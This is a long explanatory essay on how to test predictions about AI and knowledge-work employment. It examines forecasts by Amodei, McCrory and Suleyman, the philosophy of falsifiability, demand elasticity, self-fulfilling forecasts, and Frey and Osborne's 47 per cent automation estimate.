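# Testing predictions about AI, knowledge work and the value of human expertise

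## What is being predicted about AI and knowledge work

Knowledge work is paid work whose main product is information, analysis, decisions or advice, such as the work of accountants, programmers, lawyers, managers and clerks. People have predicted for seventy years that computers would take over much of it, and AI systems that can write, reason and operate software have set off a new round of contradictory predictions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in November 2026 that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level white-collar workers within five years and cause a serious employment crisis, as Puri (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make US unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Lichtenberg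 (2026) described this disagreement in the Fortune article *Anthropic's head of economics just explained…*. The labour economist Guy Berger, in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, though he expects a great deal of unpleasant change inside jobs over years and probably decades.

### The information economy and its size

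All of these predictions concern what economists call the information economy, the part of the economy that produces, processes and sells information. It has no natural boundary. The idea goes back to *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States* (1962), in which the economist Fritz Machlup added up what the country spent in 1958 on some thirty branches of activity, from universities to the post office. The total was $136.4 billion, or almost 29 per cent of gross national product (GNP, the value of what a country's residents produce in a year). Education made up 44 per cent of that total, and communications media such as publishing, broadcasting and the telephone another 28 per cent. The rest was information services such as law and brokerage, research and development, and information machines.

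Machlup's estimate of the knowledge industry's share of GNP depends heavily on what he counted. He included $20.7 billion in wages that high-school and college students gave up by studying, which official statistics leave out, and he enlarged GNP to match. Removing that item from both the knowledge total and GNP lowers the share to about 25 per cent. Machlup thought that removing the doubtful items would leave the share near 29 per cent, which is true for the small ones. *Fritz Machlup, the "Knowledge Industry," and Alvin Toffler* (1996), a short online note, criticizes his definition as broad enough to include stationery, typewriters and advertising. Because he counted by industry, his total also included cleaners in research laboratories but mostly left out bookkeepers at steelworks.

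Marc Porat's *The Information Economy* (1977), a study for the US Department of Commerce, counted both the information goods and services that are sold, which it called the primary sector, and those that firms and agencies produce for their own use, such as bookkeeping, which it called the secondary sector. Porat measured value added (what a firm sells less what it buys in), whereas Machlup had measured spending on final products. Godin (2008), in a history also called *The Information Economy*, reports that Porat put the primary sector at 25.1 per cent of GNP in 1967 and the secondary sector at 21 per cent, for a total of 46 per cent.

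Most of the increase from Machlup's 29 per cent for 1958 to Porat's 46 per cent for 1967 comes from differences in accounting, not from change in the economy. Porat's primary sector, the part that most resembles Machlup's list of industries, was smaller than Machlup's figure. When the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tried to make similar estimates for nine of its members, its statisticians had to use industrial classes that dated from the 1930s. Godin recounts that those classes put digital computers under non-electrical machinery and had no code for microprocessors.

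Current predictions also depend on their definition of knowledge work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a modelling study from Anthropic's research institute, divides US workers into "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public version of the model, 62 per cent of workers count as knowledge workers. "Half of knowledge work" therefore covers far more workers than it would if the term included only lawyers, accountants and programmers.

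### Tasks, occupations and jobs

To be more exact, researchers study individual tasks. A task is one activity, such as drawing blood. An occupation is a set of tasks grouped under a job title, such as nurse, and a job is one person's position in an occupation. Most studies of AI and US employment get each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database.

Anthropic uses a nurse's bundle of tasks as an example. AI might take over charting vital signs and ordering supplies, and it can help draft discharge instructions or plan the shift, but it cannot bathe a patient. The nurse also gains new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system triages new arrivals, so the job remains but the daily work changes. O*NET describes existing work, so a count based on it will miss tasks that have yet to appear, and there can be many of these. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a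 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that 60 per cent of US jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

Korinek and colleagues also distinguish between a task and an instance of it. For example, reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one particular contract is an instance. AI may be able to do the task while people still handle most of the instances. In the middle of their three scenarios, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it without AI.

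McCrory reports that no occupation in O*NET has all its tasks handled by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) similarly suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Jobs could still be lost without any being fully automated. If AI does 60% of the work in an occupation, a smaller staff could do the remaining 40%, though whether the staff shrinks depends on other factors.

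### From capability to pay

Nearly every prediction about AI and work relies on the same chain of events, whether or not its author spells it out. An AI system becomes able to do certain tasks, and firms adopt it, quickly or slowly. The system then replaces the people who did those tasks (automation) or helps them do more (augmentation). The product gets cheaper or better, and customers may or may not buy more of it. Together, these steps determine the effect on employment and pay.

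AI's capabilities have advanced enormously, but so far without a visible change in employment. Tawil describes a test by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built from professional tasks that took experts an average of seven hours. In March 2026, judges rated the work of OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 equal to or better than a professional's 83 per cent of the time. By November, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), AI systems were completing entire remote-work projects unassisted. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). The same article reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear sign of AI's effects in employment figures.

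Tawil sorts the people who argue about this into three camps, which differ over AI's capability, its adoption and the demand for human work. The alarmed, including Amodei, expect AI to do most white-collar tasks within five to ten years, expect employers to adopt it readily, and doubt that enough new work will appear. The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think the process will take decades because AI's output is unreliable and reorganising firms takes a lot of work. The excited, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, can accept much of what the alarmed predict about capability, because they expect cheaper output to create more demand for people than automation removes.

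Demand gets the least attention, but it can reverse the predicted effect on jobs. A tax office with ten preparers, each working 2,000 hours a year, completes 10,000 returns a year if each return takes two hours. If an AI system cuts the time per return to one hour, the number of preparers the office needs depends on how many returns use the AI, how much of the saving reaches customers as a lower price, and how strongly customers respond. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent.

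| What happens after AI halves the time | Returns a year | Preparers needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI on every return, no extra customers | 10,000 | 5 |
| AI on half the returns, no extra customers | 10,000 | 7.5 |
| Price halves, elasticity 0.5 | 14,100 | 7.1 |
| Price halves, elasticity 1 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Price halves, elasticity 1.5 | 28,300 | 14.1 |
| Price falls by a fifth, elasticity 1.5 | 14,000 | 7 |

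The technology is the same in every row. When the price falls in full proportion to the time saved, the number of preparers is 10 × 2^(e − 1), where e is the elasticity of demand, so the office grows if e is above one and shrinks if it is below. Machlup gave the same condition in 1962 for consumers to spend a larger share of their income on a knowledge service as it gets cheaper, and he suspected that paperbacks and long-playing records had met it. In Tawil's supermarket, at the other extreme, one employee watching four checkout kiosks replaces four cashiers, because nobody buys more groceries when the queue moves faster. Tax returns look closer to groceries, since a household files once a year, though people who now fill in their own forms might pay a preparer if the price fell.

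The corresponding elasticity for the whole economy, between one task and another, is disputed. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which assumes that human work shrinks somewhat wherever AI makes it faster, but they cite published estimates above and below one. Lichtenberg writes that in May 2026 Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 per cent and multiply their output about tenfold. That requires customers for ten times the output. A month later Amodei was again warning of lasting job loss. Berger argues that anyone who predicts both explosive growth and mass unemployment should explain what all the extra output is for and who gets it.

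Who gains or loses in the tax office also depends on how AI's time savings are spread across returns and how fast pay adjusts. AI might save an hour on every return, or it might complete the simple returns by itself and not help with the hard ones. The total hours saved could be the same, but in the second case the junior staff who learned the trade on simple returns would have nothing left to do. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI lowers demand for cognitive workers, which leads to job losses if firms are slow to cut wages and mostly to lower pay if wages fall quickly. A prediction about unemployment alone can therefore be right even if knowledge workers become poorer.

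### Four kinds of claim

People use the word "prediction" for claims about different links in this chain. A capability claim is about what a machine can do, and in principle anyone can check it by trying the machine on the work. Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, made a prediction in November 2026 that covers more than capability. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently Unemployable'* (2026), he expects superhuman AI by the end of 2027 and thinks that almost everyone could then be permanently unemployable and living on welfare. The 2027 date is a capability claim, but the unemployability follows only if adoption, replacement and demand all quickly move against workers.

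An exposure estimate gives the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Anthropic's research on labour market impacts cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad; a decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. Comparing exposure estimates with employment forecasts is misleading. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected in 2024 that AI would be ready to take over or heavily aid only about 5 per cent of jobs within ten years, and the bank Goldman Sachs, which expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. Both figures seem reassuring, but neither confirms the other, because Acemoglu's is about what AI could do to jobs and Goldman's is about people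 out of work.

A scenario describes what would follow if certain assumptions held. Korinek and colleagues write of theirs, "The scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them." In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The extreme numbers are the ones that get repeated. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported overall unemployment of nearly 12 per cent and a fall of more than 20 per cent in white-collar employment, along with McCrory's reminder that none of this is predetermined. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest case already understated the data.

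A scenario becomes something like a forecast when someone says which assumptions they believe. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would manage various tasks, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. With the median answers as inputs, the model gave a result close to the middle scenario, with cognitive employment about 4 per cent lower by 2030. About a tenth of respondents gave answers that led to the extreme scenario.

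A proper forecast names an outcome, a date and ideally a probability. McCrory's sentence comes close. US unemployment stood at 4.2 per cent in June 2026, and he expects no noticeable rise within the following year, "at least not because of AI". His sentence leaves open how large a rise would be noticeable and how anyone would establish that AI had caused it.

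## When a prediction about AI and jobs can be proved wrong

In July 2027 two people could look at the same US unemployment rate and disagree about whether McCrory's forecast had come true. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it rules out something that people could observe. He called such a theory falsifiable, which means that evidence could refute it, not that it is false. For example, "US unemployment will be above 10 per cent in May 2030" is falsifiable, though probably wrong. "AI will transform office work" is probably right, but it is consistent with any level of unemployment.

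Popper started from the fact that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. Similarly, the forecast "AI will never run an accounting firm on its own" could be disproved tomorrow but can never be confirmed. The opposite is true of "AI will one day run an accounting firm on its own", which could come true tomorrow but can never be disproved, because it could always still happen later. Adding a date makes it possible to confirm or disprove either forecast.

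### What a failed forecast refutes

Even a forecast with a specific date rarely tests a single idea. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists always test a hypothesis together with assumptions about their instruments, the conditions and other laws, so a wrong result shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument from physics to knowledge in general in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

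Forecasts about jobs depend on many assumptions. Suppose someone argued in 2025 that AI would soon do junior lawyers' work as well as they do, and that US law firms would therefore employ half as many juniors by 2030. That drop would show up only if firms bought the AI and used it in place of juniors, clients did not respond to lower prices by ordering much more work, no boom or new law propped up employment, and the statistics distinguished juniors from other lawyers. If the number of juniors holds steady, the forecaster can give up any one of these assumptions and keep the rest of the argument. Slow adoption is the easiest to blame. In a September article on Anthropic's scenarios, Fortune (2026) noted that AI models could do amazing things and still have minimal economic impact if nobody used them. That is true, but a forecaster could also prepare it in advance as an excuse for a failed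 prediction.

In 1970, Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked alongside Popper in London, tried to distinguish good excuses for a failed prediction from bad ones. He let scientists protect a theory's central idea by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the change made new predictions and some of them came true. He called such changes progressive, and changes that only explain away a failure degenerating. In the nineteenth century, for example, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, and observers found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and Le Verrier again made a testable prediction, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed, Vulcan.

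The law-firm forecaster can also make a claim that could be proved wrong. If slow adoption saved juniors' jobs, firms that adopted AI early should employ fewer juniors than similar firms that waited, and a researcher can check this. The claim that job losses will just take longer cannot be proved wrong. The same test applies to an economist who predicted no losses and then saw junior jobs disappear. High interest rates might be the cause, but then junior jobs that AI cannot do should have disappeared just as fast, and both kinds should return when interest rates fall.

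Amodei's revisions are harder to classify. His more hopeful argument of May 2026, about people expanding the tenth of a job that AI leaves them, implies that output in automated occupations should multiply while employment holds up. His earlier warnings did not imply this. By June he was describing lasting job loss as possibly "an intrinsic property of the technology". The two positions cover both rising and falling employment, so testing them requires knowing when each applies. Lichtenberg suggests a condition, which is that the growth in demand that saves jobs takes time. Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. If speed decides the matter, jobs should survive in the occupations that AI changes slowly and disappear in those that it changes quickly. That is a new prediction in Lakatos's sense, though Amodei does not seem to have made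 it.

### Wording that blocks a test

Many public predictions about AI and work cannot be proved wrong because of their wording, and the simplest fault is a missing date. Kweilin Ellingrud of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, told Transformer that in "huge swaths of the economy" she did not expect generative AI to replace even most of the work "for a long time, if ever". If AI took over half of those areas by 2035, she could still reply that the other half was huge and that nine years was a long time. On the alarmed side, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the article that carried Amodei's original warning, described a consensus among business leaders that AI would hit "gradually and then suddenly, perhaps next year". Steady employment figures would fit the gradual part, so they could not prove the prediction wrong, however long they lasted.

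A prediction with a date is still hard to prove wrong if the event is vague. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that the company would "probably" have an AI in 2025 that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". That year is over, but people can still argue about whether he was right because he used three qualifiers. Axios reported it as a prediction that mid-level coders would soon be unnecessary, though his sentence contained no claim about jobs.

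The word "could" makes a prediction even harder to prove wrong. According to Axios, Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. Axios paraphrased him, so a reader cannot tell whether "could" was his word. Taken literally, the claim would be false only if such an outcome were impossible, and five years of full employment would not show that.

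Other outlets then changed the claim, some making it stronger and some weaker. Fortune (2026), writing about Amodei's January essay on the risks of AI, described a prediction that half of these jobs "will be eliminated". A review of the evidence from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) has him predicting the possible loss of half of white-collar jobs and unemployment of 20 per cent, but omits "entry-level", the lower unemployment figure of 10 per cent and the dates. The Miami Herald and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Roles* both give the share at risk as "up to 50%", a range that includes zero. Anyone testing a prediction has to go back to the earliest version, because a critic could easily refute Fortune's wording without refuting what Amodei said.

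If a prediction doesn't define the workers it covers, people can dispute whether it came true. "White-collar" covers 62 per cent of US workers if it includes sales and office staff, as Anthropic's definition of knowledge work does, and a little over 40 per cent if it means only managers and professionals. "Entry-level" might mean workers under 25, people in their first two years in an occupation, or vacancies that ask for no experience. Predictions can also leave quantities undefined. Goldman Sachs wrote in August 2025 that it was sceptical that AI would lead to "large employment reductions over the next decade", which sets a time limit but doesn't define "large". The United States has about 163 million people in work, so a 2 per cent fall would mean more than three million fewer people in work, and Goldman could still call that small. Because the bank said only that it was sceptical, it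 could also claim that it had made no forecast, even if large reductions followed.

A forecast's deadline can also move when the forecast is repeated. Amodei's window of one to five years, counted from May 2025, runs from May 2026 to May 2030. He repeated it in his January 2026 essay and at the World Economic Forum in Davos, which moves the end to January 2031. Puri reported a five-year warning again in November 2026, and if that was a new forecast, it runs to late 2031. People may issue new forecasts whenever they like, but if each one replaces the last before its deadline, none can be proved wrong. Keeping every version and testing each against its own date avoids this problem.

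Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to prove wrong, a problem Popper struggled with. If a forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance, the forecast is not refuted whether or not the event happens, because a single outcome can refute only forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent. An outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose Anna gives mass displacement by 2030 an 80 per cent chance and Ben gives it 5 per cent. If it does not happen, Ben gave that result a 95 per cent chance and Anna gave it 20 per cent, so the evidence favours Ben by almost five to one. If Anna had said 10 per cent, the same result would hardly distinguish them. Comparisons like this can be turned into scores when repeated over many forecasts.

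### Two ways to rewrite Amodei's warning

Forecasting tournaments deal with these faults by setting resolution criteria in advance. These criteria specify the rule, data source and date used to decide whether a forecast came true. Otherwise, anyone could pick a measure that suits them after seeing the results. Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory took a similar precaution in March 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), they built their measure "before meaningful effects have emerged" so that later findings would be more reliable than analysis after the fact.

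Amodei's sentence contains two forecasts, one about entry-level jobs and one about unemployment, and the first could come true without the second. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so raising unemployment from 4.2 to 10 per cent would put almost ten million more people out of work. If half of all entry-level knowledge workers lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, unemployment would reach 10 per cent only if nearly one knowledge worker in five counted as entry-level. It would reach 20 per cent only if more than half did. For the unemployment forecast to come true, job losses would therefore have to spread well beyond entry-level work, for instance because people without pay spend less. The two forecasts need to be resolved separately.

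The unemployment half of the prediction is fairly easy to define. It comes true if the official US unemployment rate reaches 10 per cent in at least one month from June 2026 to May 2030. The jobs half is harder to define because there are two reasonable ways to measure it. The obvious one is to count how many young people hold such jobs. Counting how many get hired is equally reasonable, because *Behind the Curtain* describes firms that stop creating jobs and filling vacancies before they replace anyone. Both rewritings below use the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and treat ages 22 to 24 as entry-level.

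| | Counting jobs held | Counting hires |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People aged 22 to 24 in management, professional, sales and office occupations | People of that age who started a job in those occupations within the past year |
| Data series | Survey average for March to May 2030 | Survey total for the 12 months to May 2030 |
| Threshold | No more than half the level five years earlier | No more than half the level five years earlier |
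| Probability | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Verdict if firms halve hiring in May 2028 and dismiss nobody | False | True |

The verdicts differ because a workforce shrinks more slowly than hiring does. Suppose firms take on 100 people a year, all aged 22, and none leave before 25. At any time, 300 people aged 22 to 24 hold these jobs. If firms cut hiring to 50 a year in May 2028, then by May 2030 the group has 200 people, 100 hired before the cut and 50 in each of the two years after it. The number of jobs has fallen by a third, although hiring has halved. For the number of jobs to halve by May 2030 without any dismissals, hiring would have to halve by May 2027 and stay at that level.

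Both versions are reasonable. A parent with a child about to graduate would care about hires, and a finance ministry would probably care about the number of people in work. The 50 per cent probability is invented, since Axios gave none, and only Amodei could say what it should be. Both versions also leave out the cause, so a deep recession could make either come true even if AI had no effect. Adding "because of AI" would bring the test closer to what Amodei meant, but the result would then depend on an economist's estimate of what would have happened without AI.

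### Fourteen months into a five-year window

McCrory's essay of July 2026 seems at first to be evidence against the prediction of his own chief executive, Amodei. He saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. There were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. Lichtenberg concludes that the data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original scenario.

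That is too strong for the timing. When McCrory wrote, two months of the forecast period had passed and 46 remained. Suppose a forecaster gave the collapse a 50 per cent chance, equally likely to happen in any month from June 2026 to May 2030. After two months without a collapse, the probability should fall only to 49 per cent. It would fall to a third after two years and a fifth after three. McCrory's findings do count against the belief, in mid-2025, that mass replacement had already begun. They also weigh against a steady decline starting in May 2025, which would have removed nearly 12 per cent of entry-level jobs by the time McCrory wrote, although figures for workers of all ages might not show a fall among beginners.

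McCrory's comparison also doesn't measure what Amodei was talking about. US statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one counts in the national unemployment rate but not in comparisons between occupations. If firms respond to AI by not hiring beginners, the people they turn away are the ones most likely to be missing from McCrory's comparison. McCrory did note that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had slowed over the previous year. Other researchers have found the same, though the cause is disputed. His report therefore provides little evidence for or against the version of the warning measured by hires.

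McCrory's own forecast, by contrast, can be tested within a year. If unemployment rises to 6 per cent by July 2027, he can still blame trade policy or interest rates, since he ruled out only a rise caused by AI. He also left himself a way out for the longer run by conceding that, if AI begins to automate innovation itself, standard economic models allow for something like the extreme outcome that Amodei fears.

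### Suleyman's 12 to 18 months

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a prediction in February 2026 that people will be able to check much sooner. He made it in an interview with Roula Khalaf, editor of the Financial Times, which the newspaper posted on 12 February, according to TechSpot. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people "will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, so the deadline falls between February and August 2027.

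Suleyman's forecast is better than Amodei's because it has "will" where Axios had "could", names occupations, and has a near deadline. But Suleyman doesn't define "fully automated". If he means that an AI system can do most of these tasks from start to finish as well as a professional, he has a good chance of being right, given how well AI systems already did on professional tasks and remote-work projects in 2026. To test this, expert judges who don't know which work came from a machine could decide whether unaided AI matches professionals on more than half of the official task list for each of his four occupations.

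If instead the phrase means that firms will have handed most of this work over to AI by August 2027, he will very probably be wrong, though he may be nearly right about what AI can do. Even the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues does not get that far by 2030.

Several outlets turned the prediction into a claim about jobs. The day after the interview was posted, Fortune (2026) wrote that law and business graduates had 18 months until they were "out of luck". The OECD's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database with a machine-written summary, listed the prediction under 16 May 2026. Counting 18 months from that date gives a deadline of November 2027, which is three months too late.

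In June Suleyman objected that he had said "tasks", and that this "does not mean jobs". The February transcript supports him on this point, but Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* presented the objection as a retreat. So did Tech.co's *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, which grouped him with Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Suleyman also restated the prediction, saying that mundane office tasks would "increasingly become digitized, automated". This version dropped "most", "fully" and the deadline, and described a change that had been under way since the invention of the spreadsheet.

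He shifted further in October. Sina's *10年内仅5%* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "only 5 per cent within ten years", has him citing a forecast by Daron Acemoglu that only about 5 per cent of human work would go to AI over the next decade. The headline presented this as reassurance that AI would not take jobs on a large scale. Reassuring forecasts pick up errors when repeated, just as alarming ones do. Acemoglu's figure, from 2024, was about what AI would be able to do, not about work lost. The deadline had probably slipped too, since a decade from 2024 ends in 2034 and a decade from October 2026 ends in 2036. The February prediction covered most of the tasks of most white-collar workers, which would be something like 30 per cent of all work, so it and the 5 per cent figure cannot both be right about what AI can do. The 5 per cent figure is already hard to reconcile with AI's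 performance on professional tasks.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

A forecast about jobs can change the outcome it predicts, because it reaches the people who hire, study and pass laws. The sociologist Robert Merton described two ways this can happen. In 1936 he pointed out that Karl Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had helped to inspire the labour movement, which then made the misery less likely. This is a self-defeating prophecy. In 1948 he described the opposite, a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief makes people act in a way that makes it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear that it is failing and all withdraw their money.

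Amodei hoped his forecast would work as a warning. He told Axios that "the first step is warn", and that workers would be a little better off just for having heard the warning. IBTimes UK described the risk as a spike in unemployment "if nothing is done". If governments act and unemployment stays low, he could fairly say that the warning worked, but he could say the same if the danger had never been real. A conditional forecast, which assumes some other event, avoids this problem. An example would be "if Congress passes no wage insurance by 2028, unemployment will reach 10 per cent by May 2030". But if Congress does pass it, the forecast can't be tested.

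A prediction that AI will reduce jobs can fulfil itself even if AI doesn't improve. Axios disclosed that its managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before the company approves it. It also described executives pausing new vacancies until they could tell whether AI would do the work better. A firm that freezes hiring because it expects AI to improve has cut jobs based on a forecast. It may hire again if the AI disappoints, but until then the drop in vacancies would look the same in the data as if AI were doing the work.

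The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast about society can be accurate even when people react to it, which some thinkers had believed impossible. Suppose that unemployment would reach 12 per cent without a published forecast, and that politicians respond to any forecast above 4 per cent with measures that cut the actual rate by 0.6 points for each point above 4. A forecast f then leads to unemployment of 12 − 0.6 × (f − 4). If the published forecast is 12 per cent, unemployment will be 7.2 per cent and the forecaster will look like an alarmist, but a forecast of 9 per cent will be exactly right. The correct public forecast is a fixed point, a number that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

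A graph can show the general argument, with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting unemployment rate on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100 per cent. The two are equal along the diagonal. The outcome cannot be below 0 or above 100, so the curve of outcomes starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, and every point where it does is a correct public forecast.

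The argument can fail when people's reactions change abruptly at some threshold, because there may then be no forecast that stays correct once it is published. Suppose Congress passes emergency measures only if the official forecast reaches 8 per cent, and unemployment will be 6 per cent with the measures and 12 per cent without them. Any forecast below 8 per cent leads to 12, and any other forecast leads to 6. In other cases, more than one forecast could come true. For Merton's bank, "it will survive" and "it will fail" are both correct once enough people believe them, so whoever speaks first may decide the outcome. The larger difficulty is practical, because the forecaster has to know how people will react, and that may be harder to predict than unemployment itself.

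In an experiment measuring one such reaction, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed tax advisers in Germany between November 2024 and April 2025. They wrote to more than 80,000 addresses from the official register and received 1,736 usable responses. Respondents estimated the share of core tasks in each of four occupations that machines could already do. A random three quarters of them then saw how some or all of their guesses compared with scores from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The scores were 100 per cent for tax clerks, 80 for certified tax assistants, 62 for tax advisers and 57 for auditors. The remaining quarter saw only their own guesses.

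Nearly everyone guessed too low. For clerks, 99.3 per cent of respondents did so, but the official score was 100, so any lower guess was an underestimate. Respondents who saw all four scores raised their estimates by about 13 percentage points for clerks, 12 for assistants and 9 for auditors and advisers. Almost all the respondents were tax advisers, and they raised their estimates least for their own occupation.

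The firms' plans for hiring and dismissals did not change. The researchers linked the responses to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in actual vacancies either. The firms' expectations of revenue and profit rose, as did their plans for training and for adopting AI, but they expected almost no wage growth. Fees for tax advice in Germany are largely fixed, so a firm whose clerks work faster earns more by taking on more clients. A shortage of clerks gave firms another reason to keep the ones they had.

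In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, employers' hiring barely reacted to the news. If that held everywhere, forecasters could publish what they privately believed, but it probably does not. The firms were small, with a median of nine employees, and those that answered may differ from the large majority that did not. The employers also saw scores for what machines could do, which the researchers do not treat as a prediction of job losses. An employer might react quite differently to being told that half of all clerks would be gone by 2030. The comparison group had also seen two years of warnings about AI in the news, so the experiment measured the effect of adding one more number to those warnings.

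## Exposure to AI and actual job loss

Brüll and colleagues showed German tax advisers exposure scores of 100 per cent for tax clerks and 62 per cent for the advisers' own occupation. Researchers have published many sets of such scores, and journalists, governments and worried employees often read them as forecasts of job loss. The best-known figure of this kind, that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk from computers, dates from 2013, nine years before ChatGPT.

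### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, published the figure in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They wanted to know which US occupations computers could take over completely. They began with human judgement because rankings built from statistics alone had gone wrong. One earlier ranking of how easily firms could move jobs abroad used only O*NET data, and it put lawyers and judges among the easiest to move and data-entry clerks among the hardest.

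Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks and 0 if not, and included only occupations they felt sure about. The 37 occupations labelled 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers and accountants, and the 33 labelled 0 included surgeons, clergy, waiters and economists.

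Next they chose nine traits that O*NET rates for every occupation to represent three things they thought computers did badly. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and physical handling. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence.

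They then fitted a statistical model that used the nine ratings to predict the 70 labels. The model gives each occupation a number f, which can be any size, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). An f of 0 becomes 50 per cent, an f of 2 becomes 88 per cent and an f of −2 becomes 12 per cent. Frey and Osborne calculated f with a Gaussian process, which allows the effect of one trait to depend on the others, whereas an ordinary regression would add up the nine ratings with fixed weights. They used the fitted model to calculate a probability for all 702 occupations that had the necessary data, which together covered 138 million jobs.

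To check the model, Frey and Osborne fitted it to a random half of the labelled occupations, predicted the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model ranked the pair correctly about nine times in ten. The labels therefore follow a pattern in the nine traits, but they could still be wrong. Frey and Osborne accepted that nobody can tell whether an occupation is automatable until a computer does the work.

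In the last step, Frey and Osborne put every occupation with a probability of automation of 0.7 or more in a high-risk group and added up its workers, which gave the headline figure of 47 per cent of US employment. Another 19 per cent worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 per cent in occupations below 0.3. The 47 per cent therefore includes every worker in an occupation at 0.71 and none in an occupation at 0.69.

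The method gives no particular reason to set the cut-off at 0.7. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) recalculates the share at other cut-offs, and also replaces the Gaussian process with an ordinary logistic regression fitted to the same 70 labels. It excludes self-employed people, so its figure at 0.7 is 48 per cent rather than 47.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of jobs, Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Share of jobs, ordinary logistic regression |
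|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% |

A third of employees worked in occupations with probabilities of computerisation between 0.5 and 0.9. Frey and Osborne could have published 64 per cent or 31 per cent with as much justification, by setting their cutoff at 0.5 or 0.9.

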